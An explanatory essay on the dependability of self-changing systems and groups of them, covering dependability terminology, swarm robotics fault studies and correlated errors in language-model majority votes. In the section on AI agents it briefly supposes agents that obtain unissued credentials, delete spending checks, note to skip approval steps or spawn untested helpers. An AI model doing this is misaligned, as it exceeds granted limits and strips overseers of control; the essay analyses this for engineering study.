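# Dependability of systems of systems, swarms and societies made of self-adapting, self-evolving and self-replicating AI

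## What dependability means, and three ways a system can change itself

In computer engineering, dependability is the ability of a system to deliver service that people have good reason to trust. Engineers usually establish it for one system at a time. They build the system, test it, accept it for use, and treat the test results as evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Increasingly, systems work in groups. A group may be a system of systems (separately run systems that together offer what none offers alone), a swarm (many similar units that react to what is near them) or a society (systems with roles and shared norms). Some members can also adjust themselves, acquire abilities that nobody gave them, or produce working copies of themselves. If engineers have tested every member of such a group and found each one sound, what do they know about the group once its members start to change?

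Engineers have rules for inferring the soundness of a whole system from the soundness of its parts. These rules hold if the parts are known and fixed, behave steadily, influence one another within bounds and do not all fail together. The kind of change a system makes matters because retuning itself under load does not strain these conditions in the same way as writing its own successor.

### Dependability and its vocabulary

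The vocabulary of dependability goes back to a joint committee that two professional bodies formed in 1980. Its work led to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which gives two definitions. The older one is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The newer one is the ability to keep service failures from being more frequent or more harmful than is acceptable. A machine that runs for years without trouble, although nobody had good grounds to expect it, meets only the newer definition. Self-changing systems tend to have trouble meeting the older definition first, because a change may leave the service as good as before even though the old tests no longer justify trust in it.

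People decide what level of dependability is acceptable. The air traffic control system AAS, which was meant to replace ageing systems in the United States, was initially allowed 3 seconds of complete outage a year. The new contract of 1994 allowed 5 minutes, a hundred times as much, so the same design could fail the first limit and meet the second.

Avižienis and colleagues break dependability into five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service and reliability is its continuity, which are different things: a server that drops out for one second every hour is available more than 99.9% of the time, but no job longer than an hour will run on it undisturbed. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Maintainability is the ability to undergo modification and repair. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and it becomes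 awkward as soon as a system alters itself routinely, because then somebody has to decide which alterations are improper. (For security purposes they read "improper" as "unauthorized", which helps only if someone has written down what the system has authority to change.)

A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service departs from correct service. For example, a warehouse robot's software might convert pounds to kilograms wrongly for one type of crate. This fault is dormant until such a crate arrives. The robot then holds a wrong weight in memory, which is an error, and the error is latent until something detects it. If the robot never uses the weight, no harm follows. If the wrong weight makes it grip too weakly and drop the crate, the robot has failed.

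That is not yet a failure of the warehouse as a whole. Avižienis and colleagues treat a system as a set of components that are themselves systems, and when a component fails, the error is still internal to the larger system. Whether the error affects the warehouse's service depends partly on redundancy, because a second robot may pick up the crate in time for the lorry, and partly on whether the service needs the damaged part of the state. A failure rate measured on one robot is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate of the warehouse, even before any robot changes itself.

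In this vocabulary, service is correct when it fulfils the system's function, which is what people intend the system to do. The written specification only describes that function. A service can fully meet its specification and still fail because the specification describes the function wrongly, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that such failures can be open to dispute. The problem is worse when a system has given itself a new function, because nobody intended or specified that function and so there is nothing to measure the service against.

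Engineers pursue dependability by four means. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system, fault tolerance avoids failures when faults are present, fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults, and fault forecasting estimates how many remain, how often they will cause problems and with what consequences. Prevention and tolerance create the ability to deliver trustworthy service, while removal and forecasting create justified confidence in that ability. Self-change can strengthen tolerance, as when a robot learns to drive with one dead motor, but it can also weaken forecasting because the earlier forecast was made for the robot before it changed.

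This scheme already covers change during use. Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into development, which ends when the system passes its acceptance tests, and use. They count every modification during use as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development that can introduce new faults in the same ways. One example is the reconfiguration fault, a wrong setting introduced while someone changes a running system. But maintenance, they say, involves an external agent, such as a repairer or a piece of test equipment. A self-changing system can develop itself in service without such an agent, and its changes then reach users without an acceptance test unless someone has built a check into the process.

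### Adaptation, evolution and replication

A self-adapting system changes its settings or structure at run time, within the resources and limits its designers gave it. A self-evolving system acquires functions, resources or goals that its designers did not provide, either by changing itself or by building a changed successor. A self-replicating system produces another working instance of itself that can also replicate.

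Much of the thinking on how adaptation differs from evolution comes from research on cyber-physical systems, which join computing to physical processes through sensors and actuators (self-driving vehicles, for example, or home-care robots). Horváth and Tavčar (2021), in *Designing Cyber-Physical Systems for Runtime Self-Adaptation*, divide decisions between an adaptive system and its designers. The designers fix the overall objectives, the operating processes, the resources available for adaptation and the scenarios in which it may happen. The system decides whether to adapt, which of those resources to use and what procedure to follow, then makes the change. A common design is a loop that monitors, analyses, plans and executes, with a shared store of knowledge. Horváth and Tavčar note that the loop has no specific step for verifying a plan before execution or validating the result afterwards,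 and they would add both.

By their criterion, adaptation turns into evolution when new resources become available to the system at run time. These may be hardware, software or what they call cyberware (roughly, data and knowledge), and the system then adjusts its objectives, operation and relationships to suit. The criterion doesn't specify who supplies the resources. Horváth's dissertation, *Underpinning and Advancing Cognitive Engineering of Intellectualized Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), allows either for developers to provide them on request or for the system to develop them. If a technician bolts a second arm onto a robot and the robot learns to use it, the robot has made only part of the change itself. The word "self" fits best where the system obtained or made the resource without a human deciding to provide it.

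The dissertation also contains a sharper version of the test. Horváth pictures a space where each point is one way of organising the system's functions and architecture. A self-tuning system moves within the region its designers marked out. An adaptive system can stretch or shrink the space in search of a better place to operate, but it adds no new parameters. An evolving system adds parameters, and so reaches states that nobody could have described in the original terms. A reproducing system creates further spaces, possibly disconnected from the original one, each with its own objectives and parameters. A tester can state which ranges of the known parameters the tests covered, but once the system adds a parameter, those tests give no information about what happens when the new parameter varies.

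Usage is not settled. Horváth and Tavčar themselves report a recent interpretation of self-adaptation that includes setting a new goal at run time, which would count as evolution under the definitions above. Replication can occur without evolution, as when a system copies itself exactly, or with it, as when the copy has an ability its ancestor lacked. So it helps to ask two separate questions about any self-change. Does the system now have a function, resource or goal that its designers did not provide? Is there now another working instance that can itself produce instances? If the answer to both is no, and the system has stayed within its limits, it has adapted.

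### Horváth's five generations

*Order Beyond Chaos* (Horváth, Rusák and Li, 2017) arranges these abilities into five generations of cyber-physical systems. The generations increase in both self-intelligence, roughly how much a system can work out about itself and its surroundings, and self-organisation, how far it can rearrange itself. The examples below come from Horváth's dissertation.

| Generation | Self-intelligence | Self-organisation | Example |
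|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | None beyond pre-programmed control | None at run time | Assembly robots in car factories |
| First | Self-regulation | Self-tuning | A lorry that lowers a third pair of rear wheels when overloaded |
| Second | Self-awareness | Self-adaptation | A system that detects and raises a stroke patient's engagement in exercises |
| Third | Self-cognizance | Self-evolution | A proposed design with a working unit and a second unit that keeps evolving; the two swap when the second performs better |
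| Fourth | Self-consciousness | Self-reproduction | Hypothetical: a system that creates a system of systems |

Self-cognizance is a step beyond self-awareness. A self-aware system can build one model of the world that suits a given situation, while a self-cognizant system would hold several models, from different perspectives, and use whichever suit the circumstances.

*Designing next-generation cyber-physical systems* (Horváth, 2022) treats socialisation as a further development alongside intelligence and organisation. It traces the idea to robotics, where researchers had already described societies of robots that recognise one another, learn from one another and communicate, sometimes only by altering their shared surroundings. It also cites Calvano and John, who tentatively concluded in 2004 that nobody can design truly socialised complex systems with the confidence people currently expect.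 That conclusion bears more directly on dependability than anything on the top rung of the ladder.

Horváth described his 2022 paper on the ladder as tentative and partly a matter of personal opinion, and wrote in it that literally intelligent cyber-physical systems were not yet on the horizon. The dissertation calls the notion of generations speculative. In *Towards Designing Next-Generation Cyber-Physical Systems Part 1* (2026), Horváth still refers to the ladder but doubts whether systems that acquire intelligence on their own are a workable goal.

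There is also some reason to doubt that the two scales rise together. Reproduction is at the top level alongside consciousness, yet computer worms, which Avižienis and colleagues listed among malicious faults in 2004, copy themselves from machine to machine with almost no intelligence. Horváth means a richer kind of reproduction, in which offspring pursue their own objectives, so the worm is not a clean counterexample. But it still shows that a system can replicate long before anyone would call it conscious, which is a good reason to read the self-organisation scale separately.

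### The terms applied to AI agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The agent typically consists of the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), written instructions, tools and permissions, stored notes, a budget of computing time, and a surrounding program that calls the model repeatedly. Horváth and Tavčar framed their criterion for machines with sensors and motors, so applying it to these agents takes some judgement. The natural reading is to count everything in that list as what the designers provided. An agent adapts when it picks among its tools or revises its plan. It evolves when it obtains a credential nobody issued to it, or trains a changed model to take its place. It replicates when it starts another agent with the same abilities, including the ability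 to start agents. It can do this without copying any weights if both agents can call the same hosted model.

A cloud service that starts more instances under load is adapting, not replicating or evolving, even though more copies are running on more hardware. Horváth and Tavčar cite resource allocation in clouds as a typical example of adaptation, and the usual mechanism fits that classification. A controller starts the extra instances, which cannot start others. The machines come from a shared pool, up to a cap that the designers set in advance. "New resources" in the criterion must therefore mean resources beyond what the designers provided for, not machines that were merely idle. The service would replicate if every instance could start further ones, and it would evolve if it could open an account with another provider on its own initiative.

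Rewriting notes can be a bigger change than it seems. The designers gave the agent the file and the agent alters only the contents, but the contents are free text that the agent acts on. A note that a customer prefers short replies is a setting, while a note to skip the approval step whenever the approver is slow amounts to a new rule of conduct, which the designers would probably have refused. Horváth's test of new parameters is little help here, since a text file is a single parameter whose value can be almost anything. It seems better to go by the note's effect. The agent has adapted if the note steers functions it already had, within its limits, and has evolved if the note installs a goal or procedure that the designers did not provide. A mistaken note is also a latent error, because it can be harmless for weeks until a later task calls for it.

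An agent can edit its own code without evolving. If it raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, within a permitted range, it has only adapted. If it writes a script for one job and then discards it, that is ordinary tool use. An agent that adds a lasting tool to its own set has evolved. An agent that deletes the check on its spending has arguably evolved too. It has gained no new hardware or software, but it can now do something its designers had ruled out, and adaptation by definition stays within the limits. Designers who give an agent write access to its code permit changes, but they do not thereby provide every function it could write. If they did, no edit would count as evolution, and the term would be useless. The designers' tests also can only have covered functions that existed when they ran them.

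Sub-agents are harder to classify because the change extends beyond one system. If an agent hands a narrow job to a helper that cannot launch helpers of its own, the agent has adapted by temporarily altering its structure, much as the cloud service does. If the helper has the same tools, including the one for launching helpers, the agent has replicated, and its designers will need to cap the depth or number of helpers if they want to know how many agents they are running. The parent usually writes the helper's instructions as well. If it leaves out a caution or adds a goal, the helper is a changed successor as well as another instance, and nobody has tested it in that form. Tests of the parent still provide some evidence about the shared model, and perhaps about the tools, but they do not cover the helper's instructions.

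## Systems of systems, swarms and societies: what distinguishes them

When an agent launches helpers, engineers have to describe the group as well as the single system. They have three terms for such groups. "System of systems" concerns who owns and controls the members, "swarm" concerns how the joint behaviour arises, and "society" concerns rules that stay in force when a member leaves. Because these properties differ, one arrangement can fit two of the terms at once, or none.

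### Maier's two criteria

Taken literally, "system of systems" covers almost everything. A personal computer, for example, consists of a disk drive, a monitor and a processor, each of which is a system. In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, Maier (1998) uses this example to show that the phrase alone does not distinguish systems of systems from other systems, and proposes two criteria that do.

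Operational independence means that the members would still be useful to their own customers if they were separated. Managerial independence means that the members actually operate on their own, and are acquired separately and managed at least partly for their own purposes. A system of systems must have both. An air defence network does if its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate separately. A single missile does not, because its motor is of little use without its body.

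Maier rejected two popular alternative criteria, complexity and geographic spread. An air defence network with one buyer and one commander is the same kind of system whether it fits on a warship or covers hundreds of square miles. Distance limits only the kinds of link that engineers can build between the parts.

Later writers have added conditions. *Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) requires five characteristics: the two kinds of independence, geographic distribution, evolutionary development and emergent behaviour. The page *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, credits all five to Maier's 1998 paper, but that paper has only two and argues against a third. The longer list excludes few additional systems. *Looking back and forward* describes evolutionary development as a consequence of independence,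 and any system, including a personal computer, shows emergent behaviour, in that it does things none of its parts can do alone.

Maier argued that a purpose-built system could do the same job more cheaply than a group of independent members, because independent members duplicate one another's abilities. But this duplication also lets an air defence network keep working after it loses its command centre, in the last resort with a gunner using binoculars.

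The International Space Station, then still in development, was his example of an arrangement with only half of this. Different national agencies built its components, so no one body controlled them all, yet the components were of little use apart. The assembly depended on one Russian component to stay in orbit, and NASA had limited influence over whether that component arrived on time. This is bad for dependability because the other members rely on one that the coordinator cannot command.

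### Directed, acknowledged, collaborative and virtual

Systems of systems also differ in how much power a central body has over them. In a directed system of systems, that body builds and runs the whole for specific purposes, and the members can operate alone but normally serve those purposes. Maier classed most integrated air defence networks as directed.

The members of a collaborative system of systems agree on its purposes and may have a central organisation, but that organisation cannot compel them. The Internet is the usual example. The Internet Engineering Task Force works out technical standards but cannot enforce them. Large network operators provide what enforcement there is, since they can refuse to carry the traffic of a site that misbehaves.

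A virtual system of systems lacks even an agreed purpose. Maier's examples are national economies and the World Wide Web. On the Web, each site's owner decides whether to follow the published standards, and users keep finding new purposes for it.

Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) added the acknowledged type because many American military arrangements fitted none of the three existing types. These arrangements had a manager, objectives and funding for the whole, as a directed arrangement does, but the owners of the individual systems kept their own management and funding. The Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) puts most of the programmes in its pilot study in this class. Cavalcante and colleagues give an example in which city councils in one metropolitan area each own drones that can work together to watch for floods. If the councils appointed a manager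 with a budget and responsibility for flood monitoring, but each kept the right to recall its drones, they would have an acknowledged system of systems.

Builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one may fail to give its members any incentive to cooperate. The designer of a directed system can, up to a point, require members to act against their own advantage, but Maier thought members of a collaborative system were unlikely to do so. People who treat a virtual system as a collaborative one may be surprised by what it turns into. Researchers meant Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, for exchanging research information, but its users later put it to other uses, some of them illegal.

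Maier concluded that since the centre cannot redesign the members, it has to work through the interfaces, meaning the standards by which members exchange messages, and through the owners' reasons to comply. The MPEG video standards, for example, specified only how to decompress a video stream and left compression open. This was enough to make products work together, and firms could still compete on compression, so they had less reason not to take part.

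None of this makes a decentralised arrangement dependable by default. Each Internet router builds its own estimate of which connections are working, and the estimates need not agree. This lets the network work around local damage. It also left the network of 1998 prone to collapses in which traffic or routing failed collectively, and Maier noted that its protocols assumed good intentions, so a node that misbehaved by accident or design could do wide harm. (The centrally run telephone system had wide-area blackouts of its own.)

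### Swarms, and the claim that they are robust

Swarm robotics is modelled on social insects. *Swarm Robotics* (Şahin, 2005) sets out criteria that distinguish it from other work with groups of robots. The robots are autonomous, numerous, and either all alike or divided into a few groups of like robots. Each is weak or inefficient relative to the task and senses and communicates only over a short range. The criteria don't include ownership, so the councils' drones would be a system of systems and arguably also a swarm when they fly as a flock.

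Researchers usually expect three benefits from this design: robustness (the swarm keeps working when robots fail), flexibility (it copes with different tasks and surroundings) and scalability (it works at very different sizes). *Swarm Robotics* (Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni, 2021) describes greater robustness, fault tolerance and flexibility than a single robot's as goals of the field, not as properties swarms already have.

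Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined the robustness claim for one swarm design. The robots had to stay together, travel to a beacon and surround it, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill to contain it. Each robot broadcast its identity and those of its neighbours by short-range radio, and turned back when lost connections suggested that it was leaving the group. They considered six faults: failure of the motors, the radio, the collision sensors, the beacon sensor, the control software, or everything at once. They then worked out by reasoning, with some help from simulations, how each fault would affect five swarm behaviours if it occurred in under 5% of the robots.

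Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, 9 had minor effects and 6 were serious. Total failure, the worst fault for an individual robot, was the least harmful to the swarm, because the other robots steer around the failed one. A robot whose radio fails wanders off, which also has little effect on the swarm, although the stray robot may be unwelcome to people nearby. All six serious combinations involved a robot that could no longer move but otherwise worked. Its radio keeps it in the group, so it holds the others back when they try to travel.

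Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust. But they also tried a rough reliability model that points the other way. If m is the chance that a robot has dead motors and d the chance that it is completely dead, the reliability of a swarm of N robots is

R = (1 − m)^N − d^N

This is the chance that no robot has become an anchor and that at least one is alive. With m at 0.001 and d at 0.1, the best swarm size is between three and four robots. At a hundred robots the chance falls to about 0.90, because each extra robot could become an anchor. The model is harsh because it counts a single anchor as the failure of the whole swarm, and Winfield and Nembrini attached a warning to it.

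Later experiments used deliberately broken robots. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) used ten small e-puck robots that had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot turned away from neighbours that were too close. If it had not done so for 2.5 seconds, it used the flashing infrared lights on the other robots to estimate the centre of the group and turned towards it. A robot's beacon sensor could detect only whether the robot was in the beacon's light or another robot was blocking it. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, which made the whole group drift towards the beacon. The drift required at least five robots.

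Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of a broken robot, with ten runs for each case.

| Fault | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a failure that causes no delay) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s (the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs) |

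The extra minute for one dead robot could be chance, as times within each case commonly varied by more than two minutes. The extra nine minutes for dead motors are much harder to attribute to chance. A robot with dead motors keeps flashing, so its neighbours count it when they estimate where the centre is and keep turning back to it. Winfield and Nembrini had described the same mechanism for radio. With two such robots, up to three healthy ones stayed behind even in runs that succeeded.

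To turn this into reliability, Bjerknes and Winfield treated the swarm as a system that needs at least k of its N robots in working order. If robots fail independently at a constant rate λ, the chance that the swarm still works at time t is

P = Σ (i = k to N) C(N, i) · e^(−iλt) · (1 − e^(−λt))^(N−i)

Each term is the chance that exactly i robots are still working. The calculation uses a k of five and a mean time between failures of eight hours, which comes from a two-year record of 13 other robots. For ten robots, reliability starts to fall quickly after about 100 minutes, and the formula gives about 0.29 at eight hours.

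In the model as described so far, adding robots helps, but a bigger swarm also takes longer to leave a broken robot behind. The swarm's width grows with the square root of the number of robots, N, and its speed falls with the square root of N, so this time grows in proportion to N, by about 88 seconds per robot when the motors are dead. More robots also break during that time. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed, from the runs with ten robots, that a swarm survives if no more than a tenth of its members fail while it is leaving one broken robot behind. At about 35 robots, this takes so long that a tenth of them should be expected to fail. The model gives a reliability of about 0.9 for 20 robots and only 0.5 for 40. Tripling the time between failures to 24 hours lets a swarm of up to about 70 robots reach 0.9.

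The curve for those larger swarms is extrapolated from results with ten robots. It assumes that every failure is of the worst kind and that the swarm stays circular, so the figure of 40 is not reliable enough to design by. The trend is better supported, at least for this algorithm, because both the slowing and the widening follow from how the swarm moves. How far it applies elsewhere depends on the task. If any robot could do the task alone and the others only speed it up, more robots add redundancy, provided that they fail independently. If the task needs the robots to respond to one another, each robot can also hold the others back. Neither study tested flexibility.

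Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which robots detect failed neighbours and isolate them. Partial failures are the hardest to detect, since a half-working robot looks much like a working one. Many faults also develop gradually. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes resolving these before they hinder the swarm, and reports that in almost all the cases tested this worked at least as well as waiting for a fault to appear. The benefit therefore depends on added mechanisms, whereas Winfield and Nembrini had written that the swarm design itself provides fault tolerance.

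### Emergence

Engineers use the term "emergence" for behaviour of the whole that no member was given. The e-pucks' drift towards the beacon is a clear case. Nobody programmed them to head for it, and a single e-puck could not have done so because its sensor gave no direction. The anchoring was also emergent, since no robot had an instruction to hold the others back.

Cavalcante and colleagues make the stronger claim that emergent behaviour is unexpected by definition, and that someone who knew how each drone behaves still could not deduce that the drones would flock. Being unexpected and being impossible to deduce are different properties, and the swarm experiments count against defining emergence by either.

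Whether behaviour is unforeseen depends on who observes it and when. The inventors of the Web did not foresee most of its uses, but Bjerknes and Winfield chose their rules to produce the drift, and it was still emergent. Flocking can also be deduced from the robots' rules. Bjerknes and Winfield produced it by combining short-range repulsion with longer-range attraction, a combination they describe as well known. Anyone who knows those rules, the number of robots and their starting positions can simulate the flock forming. Cavalcante and colleagues are right that watching drones fly alone would not be enough to deduce how they behave together, because a lone drone never shows how it responds to a neighbour. But that response is part of each drone's behaviour, and watching two drones together would reveal some of it.

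In harder cases, the only way to find out what the whole will do is to simulate it step by step. Philosophers often call this weak emergence. They reserve "strong emergence" for behaviour that would not follow even from complete knowledge of the members, their connections and their surroundings. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in nature is strongly emergent, and nothing in the robot experiments requires it.

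The difference matters for dependability because no one could infer a strongly emergent failure from the members, while a weakly emergent one can be looked for. Winfield and Nembrini found the anchoring effect by working through a list of faults, years before the e-puck measurements. They argue that systems built on emergence should in principle be no harder to validate than other complex systems. That seems reasonable for robots whose rules do not change. If a robot rewrites its rule for responding to neighbours, earlier simulations no longer describe the swarm, even if the new rule makes the robot better at its own job.

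### What a society adds

Members of a society, unlike those of a swarm, hold roles. A role is a set of duties and permissions that belongs to a position, whoever occupies it. Norms are shared rules about what members ought to do, with some expected response when a member breaks them. An institution, such as an auction or a court, is a lasting combination of roles and norms for a recurring activity.

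Suppose a company has several software agents writing code, one of which acts as reviewer. If the company replaces the reviewer with another model, the others can keep sending it their work, because they deal with the role rather than with a particular model. They may also have a norm that no agent approves its own code, and a practice of refusing changes from any agent that breaks it. If this procedure continues after every original agent has gone, it is an institution. Institutions are useful for dependability because they allow some expectations about a member that nobody has tested. Those expectations are only as reliable as the new member is in doing what the role requires. The other agents will go on relying on a reviewer even if it approves everything.

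Whether machines can really have any of this is disputed. One objection is that norms can be broken, so a program that cannot do otherwise is constrained rather than following a norm. For example, if the software blocks agents from approving their own code, they are not complying with a norm, because they have no way to break it. This objection applies well to fixed controllers but less well to language-model agents, which can read a written rule and act against it.

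Another objection is that the society consists of people, and the machines are its equipment. Cutting off a person's access is a sanction because the person loses something, but it is unclear what a program loses. The Internet resembles a society in some respects, with a standards body, voluntary rules and exclusion for offenders, but the people who run a blocked site are the ones who mind. Similarly, Maier observed that operators' shared assumptions help hold an air defence network together, and the armed forces deliberately produce those assumptions through training.

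The objections are good reasons not to read loyalty or obligation into a group of programs. But "society" can also have a plainer meaning: a group with roles and conventions that outlast its members, where breaches regularly meet a response. An observer can check for these without settling what a machine understands. By this standard, some of the "robot societies" in the literature that Horváth drew on may not qualify, since robots can recognise and learn from one another without having any norms.

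### Comparison and hard cases

| | System of systems | Swarm | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each owner, with a centre whose power ranges from command to none | Each member, from what it senses nearby | Members within their roles, under shared norms |
| Who may join | Any system that meets the interface standards and whose owner agrees; a centre may also have to admit it | Usually any unit built to the same rules | Whoever can fill a role and passes any admission rule |
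| How alike the members are | Often very different | Identical, or a few types | Either; roles may differ even where members do not |
| What holds them together | Interfaces, and benefits to each owner | Local responses to neighbours | Roles, norms and reactions to breaches |
| Typical way of failing | A member leaves, changes or acts for its own purposes | A half-working member misleads its neighbours | Members stop complying, or a role-holder does not do the job that others rely on |

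Eckl (2018), in *Organic Computing as Chance for Interwoven Systems*, finds that a power grid with many owners has all five of the usual characteristics of a system of systems: power plants operate and earn money separately, stand far apart, open and close over the years, and together provide a stability that no single plant could. This stability is emergent, even though it is planned. Operational independence is the weakest of the five characteristics. Most home solar installations switch themselves off when the grid goes down, unless the owner has added equipment to run them separately, so they would be of little use if the grid were taken apart. The type of system of systems can also change by the hour. The grid is closer to acknowledged while plants choose what to sell at the market price, and closer to directed when a grid operator has authority to order plants to raise or lower output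 in an emergency. A plant may also belong to two systems. Eckl notes that a request for more electricity may cause a conflict at a plant that produces both power and heat, because a district heating network depends on it too.

A drone display in which one computer works out every path in advance and sends each drone its own is neither a swarm nor a system of systems, although it looks like a swarm. The drones do not respond to one another, and one company owns and directs them all. For dependability purposes, the display is a single machine with separate parts, and an error in the central plan can spoil the whole show. If the drones also steer away from neighbours that come too close, they interact locally to some extent, and the engineers then need to ask, as they would for a swarm, what happens when one drone drifts off its path but keeps flying. The councils' flood drones could be the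 same model and fly in the same formation, and still be a different kind of arrangement.

Thousands of copies of one AI model working for one company are the hardest of the three to classify. Each copy can do useful work alone, which satisfies operational independence, but managerial independence is doubtful. Sommerville's *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems* defines it as management by separate organisations under their own policies, which copies working for one company lack. Maier's wording is looser. He accepted air defence networks whose parts belong to different programme offices within one military, so the copies might just qualify if the company's departments each buy, instruct and run their own copies for their own ends.

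Being numerous and alike does not make the copies a swarm either. If each one answers its own customers and never affects the others, the group has no joint behaviour to explain. The Department of Defense uses the term "family of systems" for systems that offer similar abilities through different approaches but gain no new properties from being grouped. The copies all use the same approach, but they also gain no new properties from being grouped. "Fleet" is a reasonable everyday word for them. A fleet avoids the anchoring problem, but every copy may still share the same fault.

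The company can change this unintentionally by giving the copies a shared folder. If one copy's notes begin to affect what the next one does, the copies are interacting locally and may produce joint behaviour that nobody designed. They would still fit Şahin's criteria badly, because each copy can do whole tasks alone, but the experience with the e-pucks would now be relevant. A copy that no longer works properly but still writes plausible notes could hold up the others for longer than one that has crashed.

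## When reliable members make a reliable whole

To calculate the chance that a swarm still works, Bjerknes and Winfield used the failure rate of a single robot and the number of robots the task requires. Their formula is a composition rule, which infers a property of the whole from the properties of its members and their connections. Engineers have several such rules, most of them devised for groups whose members do not change. Even for those groups, a rule can be badly wrong, often because the members' failures are related in a way that no test of a single member reveals.

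### Chains and votes

Suppose an order in a warehouse passes through twenty steps, each done by a different machine, and comes out right only if every step goes right. Engineers call this a series arrangement. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a failure at one step makes failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that the whole order succeeds is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

18 orders in 100 go wrong, although no machine fails more than once in a hundred. For the whole chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

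Independence matters less in a chain than one might expect. However the failures are related, the chance that at least one step fails cannot exceed the sum of the steps' separate chances of failing, which is 20% here. If all twenty machines failed on the same orders, the chain would succeed 99% of the time. The rule depends more on each machine staying 99% reliable inside the chain, since a machine tested on clean inputs may do worse on inputs that an earlier machine has damaged. The rule also assumes that nobody repairs errors along the way. A check at each step that caught nine in ten failures and had the step redone correctly would raise each step's reliability to 99.9% and the chain's to about 98%.

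Redundancy works the other way round. Three machines do the same job and a voter accepts any answer that at least two of them give. If each machine fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the vote fails when exactly two machines fail (there are three such pairs) or when all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

That is about 0.03%, or roughly 34 times better than one machine. Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that strikes all three machines at once, such as a flawed map they all use. Each machine still fails about 1% of the time, but 0.1% is now shared and 0.9% is its own. The vote fails whenever the shared cause strikes, and otherwise when at least two machines fail separately:

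0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

The vote then fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as it would if failures were independent, mostly because of the shared cause. If the machines always fail together, the vote fails 1% of the time and the two extra machines don't improve reliability. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures, and a beta-factor model assigns a fixed share of failures to them.

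| Share of failures that strike every member | Vote of three fails | Vote of five fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| One in ten | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Adding two more machines cuts the failure rate thirtyfold if failures are independent, but hardly changes it if one failure in ten is shared. An engineer can't tell which row applies by testing the machines one at a time, because each machine fails about 1% of the time in every row. The voter also needs to be reliable, because the whole system fails if it does. A voter that fails once in a thousand times causes about as many failures as the shared cause in the middle row.

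### How independent language models are

The same question arises when a company has several language models answer a question and takes the majority view. Statisticians express the relation between the models' errors as a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula for how many independent voters N correlated ones are worth:

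N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Odds Law* (2026) points out that a thousand voters with a correlation of only 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent voters. This equivalence describes how much the share of votes fluctuates, which is not quite the same as how often the majority is wrong. According to a theorem in the same paper, as the group grows without limit, the majority errs in exactly those cases where shared circumstances leave each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If that is so for 5% of questions, no number of voters will get the error rate below 5%. If shared circumstances make voters less reliable but still right more often than not, a large enough group will eventually reach the right answer by majority vote. Voting can also succeed when fewer than half the votes are correct, if the correct votes agree and the wrong ones are spread over many values, as they may be in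 a long calculation.

When two language models both answer a question incorrectly, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed, so using the best model from each of three companies may provide less diversity than expected.

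This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not give the chance that both go wrong at once, which the redundancy calculation needs. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer key, which make two models that are both right appear to share a mistake. In the hiring simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, up to twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would be turned away by all twenty firms. When each firm picked a language model at random, the figure was around 20%. But some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and twenty careful human recruiters would have turned many of them away too.

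Studies from 2026 measure the effect on votes more directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly. Weak models outvoting strong ones may explain part of this, but models that failed on a question also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine models grading other models' work provides about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for judging panels in general. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models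 deciding which software packages involve cryptography were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

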